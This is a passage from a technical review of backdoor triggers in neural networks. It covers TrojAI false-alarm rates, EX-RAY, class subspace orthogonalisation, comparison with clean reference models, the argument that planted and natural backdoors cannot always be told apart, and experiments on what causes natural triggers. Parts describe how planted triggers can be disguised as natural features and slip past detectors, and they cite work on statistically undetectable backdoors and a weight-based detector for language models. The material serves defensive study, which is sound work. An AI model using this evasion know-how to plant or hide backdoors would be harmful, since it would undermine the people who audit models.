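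## Telling a natural backdoor from a planted one

After a search has found a trigger, the next question is whether somebody planted it. Detectors of planted backdoors are meant to answer this, and the TrojAI contests give an idea of how often they are wrong about clean models. In each round, the programme's evaluators took every team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. These were between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds, and between 1% and 3% in the other three. Over all twelve rounds, they were 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

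When detectors from different teams make the same mistake, something about the model is probably responsible. The evaluators therefore compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of equally large random groups of models. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training, which is training on inputs that an algorithm has altered to cause mistakes, stood out. The six misjudged models tended to have the strongest version. In round 5, which used text models, half of the 36 misjudged models came from just one of the eleven source datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. A single dataset was also over-represented among the misjudged models in rounds 6 and 9.

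These patterns are weak clues. The evaluators tested each setting separately at the 95% level, so about one in twenty would stand out by luck, and neither pattern appeared in every round. Many clean models with the same settings caused no trouble. The link with adversarial training is also odd, because the organisers had introduced it in round 3 to suppress natural triggers (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *EX-RAY*). The training may well suppress them and still produce models that look unusual to a detector. The grocery reviews could have taught the models natural backdoors, or the detectors could work poorly on models trained on those reviews. The evaluators did not establish which, so we know the 126 models were false alarms, but not whether they contain natural backdoors.

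Some false alarms have nothing to do with triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector for language models that never runs the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Each token's score is the number of standard deviations by which this measurement exceeds the average for clean fine-tuned models. The detector raises an alarm if the model's highest score exceeds a threshold, which is the highest score found in a separate group of clean models. Two clean models scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold only because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights).

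Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. The test included only six clean models, and no model in the study had more than half a billion parameters, so the result gives no useful estimate of a false-alarm rate. But it shows that a threshold set on clean models may fail on clean models trained slightly differently.

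### EX-RAY: what the trigger is made of

A detector that reconstructs a trigger at least gives an investigator something to look at. In one clean ImageNet model, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels made the model label 78% of its hummingbird pictures "junco", which is another bird. The patch looks like a junco's eye and beak. A planted yellow square normally has no such connection with its target class, and Liu and colleagues built EX-RAY to detect this difference automatically. It takes a trigger that another tool has found, along with a few clean pictures of the source class and the target class, and works as follows:

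1. Run the pictures through the network up to a late layer, where the network represents each one by a list of features.
2. Find the smallest set of features that separates the two classes. Copying these features from target-class pictures into source-class pictures must make the model answer with the target class, and copying them the other way must make it answer with the source class. Record the set as a mask M₁, with a number from 0 (keep the original feature) to 1 (copy it fully) for each feature.
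3. Do the same with the source-class pictures and copies of them that carry the trigger. The resulting mask M₂ records which features the trigger relies on.
4. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂))

The left side adds up the smaller of the two numbers for each feature, which measures the overlap. The right side is the size of the smaller mask times a threshold β between 0 and 1.

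Suppose the layer has five features and M₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), so the third and fifth features separate hummingbirds from juncos. A beak-like patch might have the mask (0, 0, 1, 0.2, 0.8). The overlap is 1.8 and both masks have size 2, so the trigger counts as natural for any β below 0.9. A yellow square might have the mask (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). Its overlap is 0.1, so it would count as planted unless β were below 0.05.

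The optimiser doesn't always find the smallest set, so two masks can differ even when they describe the same thing. EX-RAY therefore also swaps the masks. If each mask works in place of the other on more than 80% of the pictures, EX-RAY also counts the trigger as natural.

Copying in both directions matters because a trigger can also work by hiding the features that identify a hummingbird, without adding any junco features. On TrojAI round 2 models with polygon triggers, copying only from the target class to the source class caught 157 planted backdoors, while the full method caught 198. Each flagged 19 clean models.

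#### Fewer false alarms, more missed backdoors

Liu and colleagues applied EX-RAY to the triggers that ABS found in models from three TrojAI rounds and in some ImageNet models. The arrows in the table show the change from ABS alone to ABS with EX-RAY.

| Models and type of planted trigger | Planted backdoors caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
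| Round 2, photo filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
| Round 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, photo filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, photo filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patch | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also dismissed up to 30% of the planted backdoors that ABS had caught. ABS raised many false alarms partly because Liu and colleagues let it look for large triggers, so that it would miss few planted backdoors and leave EX-RAY plenty of false alarms to remove.

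Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common sabotage is. Between a fifth and a half of the models in each row of the table have a planted backdoor, which is surely a far higher share than among models that people download. If the share were one in a hundred, a set of 10,000 models would include 100 sabotaged ones. At the rates in the first row, ABS alone would flag 92 of those and about 3,910 clean models, so 2% of its alarms would be right. With EX-RAY it would flag 72 sabotaged models and about 340 clean ones, so 17% would be right. There would be far fewer false alarms to investigate, but a model flagged by both tools would still most likely be clean.

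In a test on another attack, Liu and colleagues allowed ABS to search for triggers of up to 4,000 pixels, about 8% of an ImageNet picture, and it flagged 16 of 17 clean models. EX-RAY reduced these false alarms to three and kept five of the six planted backdoors. One discarded trigger made the model classify images as "jeans", and the middle of the patch looks like a pair of jeans. The model was clean, so EX-RAY was right to discard the trigger. The patch still changes the model's predictions, though, so the triggers that EX-RAY discards are worth keeping as candidates for natural backdoors.

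#### Planted triggers that look natural

EX-RAY infers whether a trigger was planted by comparing its features with those that distinguish the source and target classes. This usually gives the right answer, but Liu and colleagues give an example of an error in each direction. In one sabotaged model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the source and target signs happened to differ in having red or white borders. Because the trigger shared features with this real difference between the classes, EX-RAY classified it as natural. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary smudge could make the model mistake one for the other. The smudge resembled nothing that distinguished the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as planted.

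An attacker can exploit the first of these errors. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that an attacker plants by relabelling a few unaltered pictures, such as green cars labelled "frog". The trigger is a natural feature of the photographs and has no particular size, so it is hard to detect with Neural Cleanse and similar tools, which look for unusually small triggers. These backdoors can also be strong. One of the paper's models classified handwritten eights on a blue background as threes 98.3% of the time, while its accuracy on clean pictures was 98.2%. A model might also reasonably use green to recognise frogs, so comparing the trigger with the target class could well make the green-car backdoor look innocent.

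### Class subspace orthogonalisation

EX-RAY sorts triggers after another tool has found them. Yang and colleagues intervene earlier, during the search, by adding a penalty to other detectors to keep the search away from a class's intrinsic features. They call this class subspace orthogonalisation. Orthogonal vectors are at right angles, so neither has any component along the other.

Yang and colleagues explain the idea with a classifier whose score for class *k* is a weighted sum of the input, w_k · y. A simple detector looks for the input *y* of length 1 that gives class *k* the highest score. The maximum is the length of w_k, and the detector suspects the class whose maximum is unusually large. They assume that training builds w_k for a clean class by adding up multiples of that class's training examples. For the attacker's target class *t*, training also adds a multiple α of a poisoned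 example *b*:

w_t = (sum of multiples of clean examples of class t) + α · b

They then require *y* to be orthogonal to every clean example of the class under test. For a clean class, w_k consists entirely of such examples, so the maximum drops to zero. For the target class, the part of α · b that lies outside the clean examples remains.

For example, suppose an input has three numbers, which measure wings, fur and a yellow square. Clean airplanes lie along the first axis and give their class the weights (5, 0, 0). Clean cats lie along the second and contribute (0, 3, 0) to theirs. An attacker adds an airplane with a yellow square, (1, 0, 2), labelled "cat", so with α = 1 the weights for "cat" are (1, 3, 2). The ordinary maximum is 5 for "airplane" and √14, or about 3.7, for "cat", so the detector would suspect the wrong class. The new condition excludes wings from the search for "airplane",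 so its maximum is 0. It excludes fur from the search for "cat", but the other two numbers still give a maximum of √5, or about 2.2, so only the class that the attacker chose has a positive score.

The clean separation depends on the assumption about training. A standard perceptron, one of the methods Yang and colleagues cite in support, also subtracts examples of other classes that it mistook for class *k*. Part of the result therefore doesn't come from the class's own examples, even if nobody tampered with the data. So in practice, the maximum for a clean class should fall a good deal but not to zero.

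A deep network needs a two-step approximation. For each class, the method first learns a mask over the features in a late layer. The model should be able to recognise the class from the features inside the mask but not from those outside it. The detector then searches as usual, but with a penalty that increases as the candidate input's features become more similar to the masked features of clean pictures. Ten clean pictures per class were enough in the experiments.

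#### Results on clean and attacked models

With the penalty, MM-BD's false-alarm rate fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on a 40-class set of small photographs. Neural Cleanse benefited less consistently. Its rate rose from 28% to 30% on CIFAR-10 but fell from 38% to 26% on traffic signs and from 90% to 72% on the photographs. Each figure comes from ten clean models searched five times each, so one model can account for ten percentage points.

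The gains on attacked models were often larger. Yang and colleagues used the fewest poisoned examples that still produced a working backdoor, which makes detection hard. For a patch that worked on a single source class in CIFAR-10, MM-BD identified the right target class in 66% of trials without the penalty and 96% with it. The rate rose from 32% to 78% for a faint chessboard pattern, but only from 0% to 20% for a trigger that warps the picture.

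Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made of features of the target class. They blended pieces of a dog's face into pictures of other classes and labelled them "dog". At the strongest setting, the triggered pictures were almost as similar to clean dog pictures (0.64 on average) as clean dog pictures were to one another (0.67). The detector still found the backdoor in 90% of trials. This is reassuring after EX-RAY's trouble with the red polygon, but the test covered only one target class and one kind of trigger.

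#### Shortcuts disappear too

Intrinsic features can be spurious, so the penalty also suppresses features that the classifier uses as shortcuts, such as the bird feeders in hummingbird pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues found that about 30% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs show all or part of a feeder, so a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one. If it does, the search may avoid feeders as well as birds.

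A detector with this penalty can therefore correctly report that nobody tampered with a model, yet miss a natural backdoor that matters to the model's users. Running the search twice, once without the penalty and once with it, solves this problem. A class that looks extreme without the penalty but unremarkable with it is a good candidate for a natural backdoor. One such class is "airplane" in the example above, whose score dropped from 5 to 0. A class that looks extreme both times may have a planted trigger, or a natural one that depends little on the features its clean pictures share.

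### Comparing the model with clean ones

The tests so far use only the suspect model and some clean pictures. Tampering is much easier to recognise if the investigator can train the same model again without it. A natural backdoor that comes from the data should also appear in the new model, while one the supplier planted should not.

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It gives a company a clean dataset and a complete training recipe, gets a model back, and has to decide whether the company added a backdoor. The backdoors in the study are semantic, which here means that the attacker adds pictures of something unrelated to the task and labels them as one of the classes, so there is no patch to reconstruct. For example, a model for ten kinds of object might learn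 to classify every picture from some extra category as "truck".

The authority proceeds as follows:

1. Train 14 clean models by the recipe, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Train 14 more with backdoors of its own choosing.
2. Measure the distance between two models by showing them the same pictures and comparing the raw scores they give to the classes.
3. Score the suspect by its median distance from the clean models.
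4. Choose the threshold that best separates the 14 clean models from the 14 poisoned ones, and call the suspect poisoned if its score is higher.

The poisoned models only help set the threshold, so the authority doesn't need to guess the company's backdoor. In the experiments, Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect, and every poisoned model had a randomly chosen class and extra category.

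They measure performance with Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned models flagged plus the share of clean models passed, minus 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result, and with 14 models of each kind, each mistake lowers it by 1/14, or about 0.07. On CIFAR-10, comparing the models on ordinary test pictures gave a J of 0.86, or two mistakes in 28, and no mistakes when training included adversarial training. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, J was 0.86 with ordinary training, 1 with moderate adversarial training and 0.86 with a stronger version. EX-RAY did little better than guessing on the same Imagenette models, with a J between 0 and 0.21, or 11 to 14 mistakes.

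Berta and colleagues chose the distance measure after trying many on some of these models, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. They later tested the same measure on three other network designs, which is a fairer check. It produced no mistakes for two of them and two mistakes for the third.

#### What the comparison cancels out

This approach deals with natural backdoors without having to define them. Berta and colleagues note that some unfamiliar pictures activate a class even in clean models, and call these "unintended" semantic backdoors. The classes of a clean model also differ widely in how many unfamiliar pictures activate them. If this comes from the data and the training recipe, the clean reference models share it, so it adds little to the distance.

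When Berta and colleagues planted their backdoors, they reasonably left out the category that already activated the chosen class most strongly in a clean model, since planting a backdoor that already exists would be pointless. As a result, they did not test the case where a supplier strengthens a weak natural response, which might be the easiest kind of tampering to pass off as natural.

The distance describes the whole model and doesn't settle where a particular trigger came from. To settle that, an investigator can run a new search on each reference model, with the same target class, limits and number of restarts. Pasting the suspect model's trigger onto the reference models' inputs is a useful first check, but a new search is a fairer comparison. The optimiser fitted the trigger to the suspect model, so it may work less well on the reference models even if they all share the weakness.

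A comparison with only 14 reference models gives limited evidence. If the suspect model is also clean, its trigger for a given class has a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7%, of being smaller than all 14 others. Over ten independent classes, the chance of this happening at least once is about 50%. The investigator should therefore pick the class in advance, or look for a gap in trigger size much larger than the spread among the reference models.

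The reference models must also be trained on data known to be clean. If the attacker's examples are still in the training set, every new model will learn the backdoor, and the comparison will make the backdoor look natural. The training recipe must also match that of the model being tested, as Khilar's false alarms showed. For a downloaded model with no published training data, the comparison is usually impossible.

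### Whether planted triggers are stronger

The two most relevant studies seem to contradict each other on whether an investigator without reference models can identify a planted trigger by its unusually high effectiveness.

The TrojAI evaluators tested the idea on the models from round 11, which classify traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. For each model, they chose a source class at random and optimised a patch to make the model give signs of that class the same wrong label. They repeated this with five random starts, and tried patches of three sizes on the sign and in the top right corner of the picture. Small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of its area, matched the form of the polygons that the contest's engineers had planted. After the evaluators excluded patches in sabotaged models that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, none of these small patches succeeded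 more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

The evaluators had to set those patches aside because the search kept rediscovering the planted triggers. Of the small patches that did exceed 80% in sabotaged models and attacked a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Apart from such cases, clean and sabotaged models were about equally easy to attack. The evaluators concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of attack.

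Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, and that clean models can be even more vulnerable because their triggers are often smaller. Their main example is a patch for a VGG16 ImageNet model that covers 0.9% of the picture and succeeds about 94% of the time.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counted. The TrojAI pictures are 256 pixels wide, and the patches in the corner were squares 16, 32 or 48 pixels wide, covering 0.4%, 1.6% or 3.5% of the picture. The smallest usually succeeded less than 20% of the time. The largest had consistently high success rates, and the middle size did only slightly worse. A patch of 0.9% falls between the smallest and middle sizes, so the ImageNet result is consistent with these. The evaluators' limit of 80% applies only to small patches on the sign.

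The reason for this restriction is that a large patch in the corner can act as a second traffic sign, and the model may be classifying that sign instead. Plain black squares and random noise in the corner had no effect at any size, so the contents of the patch did matter, but a picture with two signs doesn't have one obviously correct label.

Placement probably also made the TrojAI test harder. Its engineers put the signs at random positions and then added effects such as rain and fog, and the patch had to work despite these changes. Tao and colleagues pasted their patch directly onto finished photographs. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, which gives an optimiser many more boundaries to exploit than a set of traffic signs designed to look different. Tao and colleagues report the best of several target classes, whereas the TrojAI evaluators chose their source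 classes at random. The TrojAI test was easier in one respect, because its patch only had to cause errors on images from one class rather than all of them.

The argument from size is the weakest part of Tao and colleagues' case. They compare the smallest trigger an optimiser could find in a clean model with a trigger whose size an attacker chose. A much smaller planted trigger might also have worked, and one of Yang and colleagues' test attacks changes only a single pixel. Nobody has shown that clean models commonly have natural triggers that small.

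A trigger's success rate is therefore weak evidence of its origin by itself. If a small sticker works on 99% of stop signs, and the best equivalent sticker for comparable clean models works on 70%, that is good evidence that the backdoor was planted. A 94% success rate on ImageNet is not good evidence of planting, because triggers for clean ImageNet models can reach that rate too.

### The indistinguishability argument

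All these tests make mistakes, and Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that some are unavoidable. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, by analogy with a classic problem in statistics in which most of the data come from a distribution with a known shape and an adversary supplies the rest. Knowing the shape makes it possible to spot the adversary's data, but nobody has a comparable description of what photographs should look like.

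Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats and kept the labels, which were still correct. Models trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. Someone could have collected much the same data without meaning to plant a backdoor, by including many photographs of cats in hats.

Two people could produce identical datasets, one by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and the other by photographing cats that wore them. A method that examines only the dataset, or a model trained on it, has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More computing power or a better algorithm won't help. Khaddaj and colleagues add two examples that involve no attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding the antlers that ABS found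 can make a CIFAR-10 model answer "deer".

Every defence must therefore assume something about the clean data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, but the hats are not. Other defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the network, but attackers have designed poisoned examples that avoid this. Others assume that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones, which can be false when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some restricted types of network, a trainer can plant a backdoor that leaves almost no statistical trace in the weights.

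The argument applies only to what someone can learn from the data and the model. It doesn't rule out other evidence, such as an earlier copy of the dataset, a record of who changed it, or reference models trained on data from a trusted source. For example, anyone with the original photographs could see that the cats had no hats.

#### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then look for an assumption that an attacker can't easily violate. They propose that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, and define strength by how much the model learns from each additional example. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with a given feature when exactly *k* other examples with that feature are in its training set. The strength of the feature at that point is:

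s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A breed of dog is a strong feature if a few pictures of it quickly improve a model's performance on that breed, as can happen with a rare breed. Grass is a weak feature, because one more picture containing it changes very little. A planted trigger has to be fairly strong, because the poisoned examples take the model from not responding to it to responding reliably. If a performance score rises from −4 to 6 over 500 poisoned examples, each example adds 0.02 on average, so at some point an example must add at least that much.

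Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in equally many examples. If it isn't, some other feature in the data would make a better trigger, and they see no reason why a defence should report the planted one first.

In return, they get a method with a guarantee. They train many models on random parts of the dataset and estimate how much each training example affects the model's answer on each of the others. They then look for a group of examples that strongly support one another. They prove that the best group of the right size consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin and the estimates are accurate enough. Finding the best group exactly would take too long, so they use an approximate search, which the proof does not cover.

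They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. After they removed the highest-scoring examples (10% of the data in most cases) and trained again, the new models classified between 83% and 85% of the triggered pictures correctly, up from between 11% and 76% before the removal. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

In one of the eight settings, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and even a random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was close to zero because the model had already learned it completely. Training on random samples of 30% of the data solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues could see that something was wrong because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender wouldn't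 know this.

The assumption does not distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one. The method always removes the highest-scoring examples, so from a clean dataset it would remove those that support the strongest natural feature. It can be used to find the training examples behind a strong response, regardless of who put them there.

### When the origin matters

Tao and colleagues are right that a natural backdoor is as dangerous as a planted one once somebody knows the trigger. The backdoor's origin also makes no difference when the trigger appears by accident, as the coloured patches beside skin lesions do. The classifier's owner has to consider a backdoor of either kind a possible defect, unless the classifier is meant to recognise the trigger pattern.

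The origin of a backdoor affects what else the owner should worry about. A planted trigger means that someone had access to the data, the training or the finished weights, and may have used that access more than once. Models in TrojAI's round 4 could have several planted backdoors each. Removing only the one that a search found would be a poor response, since the same supplier may have hidden others that the search was not designed to find. Other models from that supplier are suspect too. Liu and colleagues say that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that people can use one with natural backdoors if they are careful.

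Whether a backdoor is natural or planted also affects who is likely to know the trigger. Whoever plants a trigger knows it from the start, while someone has to discover a natural one. Discovering it may not take much skill, because people can guess that a picture of a tennis ball will push a classifier toward the label "tennis ball", and an attacker without access to the target model can search a similar public model. Natural triggers such as bird feeders also appear in ordinary photographs, so they can cause errors every day without an attacker. Someone who plants a trigger has good reason to choose one that seldom appears by chance.

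Liu and colleagues consider natural backdoors between similar classes inevitable and argue that a model's makers should not be blamed for them. That seems fair for two small birds that differ mainly in the beak. Liu and colleagues suggest that publishers of models state how similar the classes are, so that users know where to expect such triggers. But they don't excuse every natural backdoor. A natural trigger between two classes that look nothing alike may mean that the dataset contains too much of some feature, which they think the dataset's makers can address.

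The owner needs to assess a trigger as a fault in the model even if the evidence about its origin is inconclusive. Whether to keep trusting the supplier is a separate decision, which may depend less on the trigger than on whether the supplier can provide the training data and let someone else repeat the training.

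## Finding out why the model responds to the pattern

An owner who is satisfied that nobody planted a trigger still needs to know why the model responds to it, because the fix depends on the cause. If the model learned the response from stickers in the training photographs, the developer needs different data, but if the response is an accident of one training run, retraining may remove it.

### The sense in which this is overfitting

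Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy can miss a natural backdoor completely. Developers use this comparison to look for overfitting, which people often give as the explanation for natural backdoors. Overfitting usually means that a model has learned accidents of its training examples and so does worse on new ones.

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used a public collection of skin photographs, with 19,298 pictures of benign lesions and 2,506 of malignant ones. Coloured patches, which are colour calibration charts, appeared in 8,973 of the benign pictures and none of the malignant ones. They split the collection at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. The rule "a patch means benign" is therefore never wrong in either part, and it correctly classifies 41% of the pictures without using any information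 about the lesion. Using this rule may well improve a model's test score.

It helps to split the error a model makes in real use into three parts:

error in use = training error + (test error − training error) + (error in use − test error)

Ordinary overfitting widens the gap between training error and test error, while a shortcut widens the gap between test error and error in use. Measuring that second gap requires data from another source. Suppose a model has an error rate of 8% in training, 9% in testing and 20% in a clinic where patches appear beside lesions of both kinds. One percentage point comes from overfitting, and eleven come from the mismatch between the collection and the clinic. Testing on more pictures from the same collection would only confirm the 9%.

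The model has learned a correlation that holds in its training data but not in the task as a whole. This can happen even with correct labels and careful training. Reese and colleagues point out that sampling bias alone can cause a clean model to learn false correlations, since training data always differ somewhat from the data the model is later used on.

Some natural backdoors are not overfitting even in this sense. For example, a model that classifies an image as "airplane" when it contains wings has correctly learned that airplanes have wings.

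### Experiments on data, architecture and training

Tao and colleagues ran the main experiments on what causes natural backdoors in image models. They varied the data, network architecture and training settings, and checked whether triggers still worked. They used only CIFAR-10 classifiers because some of the settings would have needed too much hardware on ImageNet. They tested patches and filter-like changes, each in a universal version and a version for one source class. The target was class 3 and the single source class was class 5, which are cats and dogs in the dataset's standard numbering.

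The first experiment used 100 pictures to search for triggers that worked on three downloaded models at once: a VGG13, a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet. It then tested the triggers on five other models trained on the same data. Most success rates were above 70%. The universal filter did worst, with about 50% on three of the models.

They also trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training pictures, and searched each one for a patch with the same source and target classes. The patches had success rates of 92% to 95% on the models they came from and 81% to 96% on the other two. All three patches were mostly blue.

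Architecture made more difference. When Tao and colleagues searched two models of one family, such as two ResNets, the triggers usually worked well on other models in that family and less well on models outside it. The main exception was the patch for turning dogs into cats, which worked on most architectures. They also trained a vision transformer, whose dog-to-cat patch succeeded 80.40% of the time on the transformer itself and 72.40% of the time on a ResNet-50, but patches from the ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer. The transformer's patch showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50's looked like random pixels.

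Finally, they retrained a ResNet-18 several times, changing one setting at a time, and tested the triggers from the first experiment on each version. Reducing the batch size (the number of pictures the model processes before each weight update) from 256 to 128 or 64 cut the triggers' success rates by about 20 percentage points. Changing the number of passes through the data, the learning rate or the weight decay had little effect. A different optimiser weakened the universal patch, and different learning-rate schedules affected the universal filter.

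#### How far this supports the dataset as the main cause

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come primarily from the composition of the dataset. Their results show that models trained on CIFAR-10 share many weaknesses. But the researchers trained no models on other datasets, so they cannot separate the effect of CIFAR-10 from that of the classes themselves. If the same patch also fooled a model trained on different images of cats and dogs, the cause might be what cats look like rather than something specific to CIFAR-10.

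The transformer's patch may have worked on the ResNet-50 because both models had correctly learned what a cat looks like. This is plausible because cats and dogs are similar animals and the patch resembled its target class.

The experiment with 80% subsets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because on average 80% of the pictures in one subset are also in another. If a few hundred odd photographs were responsible for the blue patches, each of the three models would have been trained on most of them. Training on two halves with no pictures in common would be a better test.

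Searching three models at once finds only triggers that exploit weaknesses the models share, so it shows that shared triggers exist but not how common they are. The ResNet-50's patches are evidence that some triggers are not shared, because they had little effect on the transformer. Both models were trained on the same dataset, so the dataset alone cannot explain the difference.

The retraining results are more convincing. Several retrained models responded to the triggers almost as strongly as the original, so the drop with smaller batches probably wasn't just caused by starting a new run. But the experiment tested only old triggers on the new models. A model that responds less to an old trigger may have acquired a new one, which only a new search would find.

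The 2022 version of the study calls the dataset a root cause and describes architecture and training as "less important". The 2024 version, in its discussion of the data experiments, calls the dataset "an important factor", and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

Chen and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison in their work on code models. They tested triggers on models with a different architecture but the same Python training data, and on models with the same architecture but Java training data. Triggers weakened in both cases, but less when the data stayed the same. This favours the dataset explanation, though the comparison was uneven. They searched two models jointly for the same-data test, which makes the triggers more likely to transfer, but only one model for the same-architecture test.

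### Four explanations for a trigger

A natural trigger can work because it contains a real feature of the target class, a spurious object or context, or a low-level regularity that people do not see, or because it exploits a quirk of one training run. The spurious objects and contexts come from the dataset, and the low-level regularities often do too, so it is more useful to ask which explanation fits a particular trigger than whether the dataset causes natural backdoors in general.

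Real features include the junco's beak and the patch that looks like a pair of jeans. Spurious objects include bird feeders and watermarks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how a VGG16 from the PyTorch collection uses Chinese watermarks to recognise the ImageNet class "carton", because training photographs of cartons contain them. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that the watermarks also affect many other ImageNet classes, and that all the networks it examined were sensitive to them.

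#### Predictive features that people do not see

The best evidence for invisible regularities comes from research on adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but are too faint or too strange for people to notice. For a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it agrees with the label on average:

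E[y · f(x)] > 0

A feature is robust if its average agreement with the label stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each picture. Suppose a faint texture measures +0.1 in every cat picture and −0.1 in every dog picture. Its average agreement with the label is 0.1, so it is useful, and a model that relied on it would make no mistakes. But an adversary who can shift each measurement by 0.2 can lower the average to −0.1, so the feature is not robust.

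To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary model would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

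A harder version of the experiment gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so anything visible in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new model still classified 43.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it must have learned useful features from the faint changes. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reject the idea that these features are accidents of a finite training sample. Two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same features, which would explain why a perturbation made for one often fools the other.

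However, these perturbations differ from picture to picture. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with fixed perturbations aimed at a chosen class, which are much closer to triggers. On ten groups of ImageNet classes, the new model got 23.2% right, compared with 74.5% for perturbations made for single pictures. Part of the drop may come from the fixed perturbations' lack of variety, since a model can memorise a fixed pattern without learning anything that applies to ordinary pictures.

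Park and colleagues also found that the fixed perturbations transferred less well between models and looked more like their target classes. When they cut the perturbations into pieces, the most effective pieces were those people could most easily recognise, such as parts of a bird or a dog's head. So invisible features probably explain a smaller share of triggers than of ordinary adversarial examples, and visible features of the target class explain a larger share.

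Researchers also disagree about whether the invisible features should count as features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted them from ordinary classifiers and tested whether other kinds of training could use them, such as training a network to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They divided the accuracy after training on the extracted features by the accuracy after training on the original pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, this ratio was 0.645 for ordinary training with labels but 0.141 or less for at least two of the three other methods. They call the features shortcuts that suit one way of training.

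This result limits the claim by Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it. The features still predict labels on new pictures, which is all a classifier needs to learn them. Li and colleagues extracted the features from models trained with labels, so it is not surprising that the features suit that kind of training best. The training method can therefore be part of why a model responds to a trigger, even when the pattern is in the data.

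#### Quirks of a training run

Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these examples bugs and propose a way to recognise them. They train four more models with the same design and data as the attacked model but different random starting weights. They measure how much the four models' average output changes when the altered picture replaces the original, and divide this by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the perturbation changes the new models' output about as much as a real change of class would, while a result near 0 means that it exploits a peculiarity of the attacked model.

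In attacks on CIFAR-10 models, a sizeable share of the successful ones with very small perturbations were bugs, while most of those with larger perturbations used features of the data. Patches greatly change the pixels they cover, which suggests that bugs are less common among triggers, but nobody has repeated the measurement on natural ones.

Wang and colleagues' explanation of natural backdoors gives the training run a larger role. If pictures had only three pixels and a trigger set the third to a fixed value, all pictures with the trigger would lie on one plane, and a perfect backdoor would give that whole plane the same label. Wang and colleagues argue that networks can form such flat regions because their neurons often behave like linear functions. Since training starts from random weights, one run may learn a flat region that another run with similar accuracy does not.

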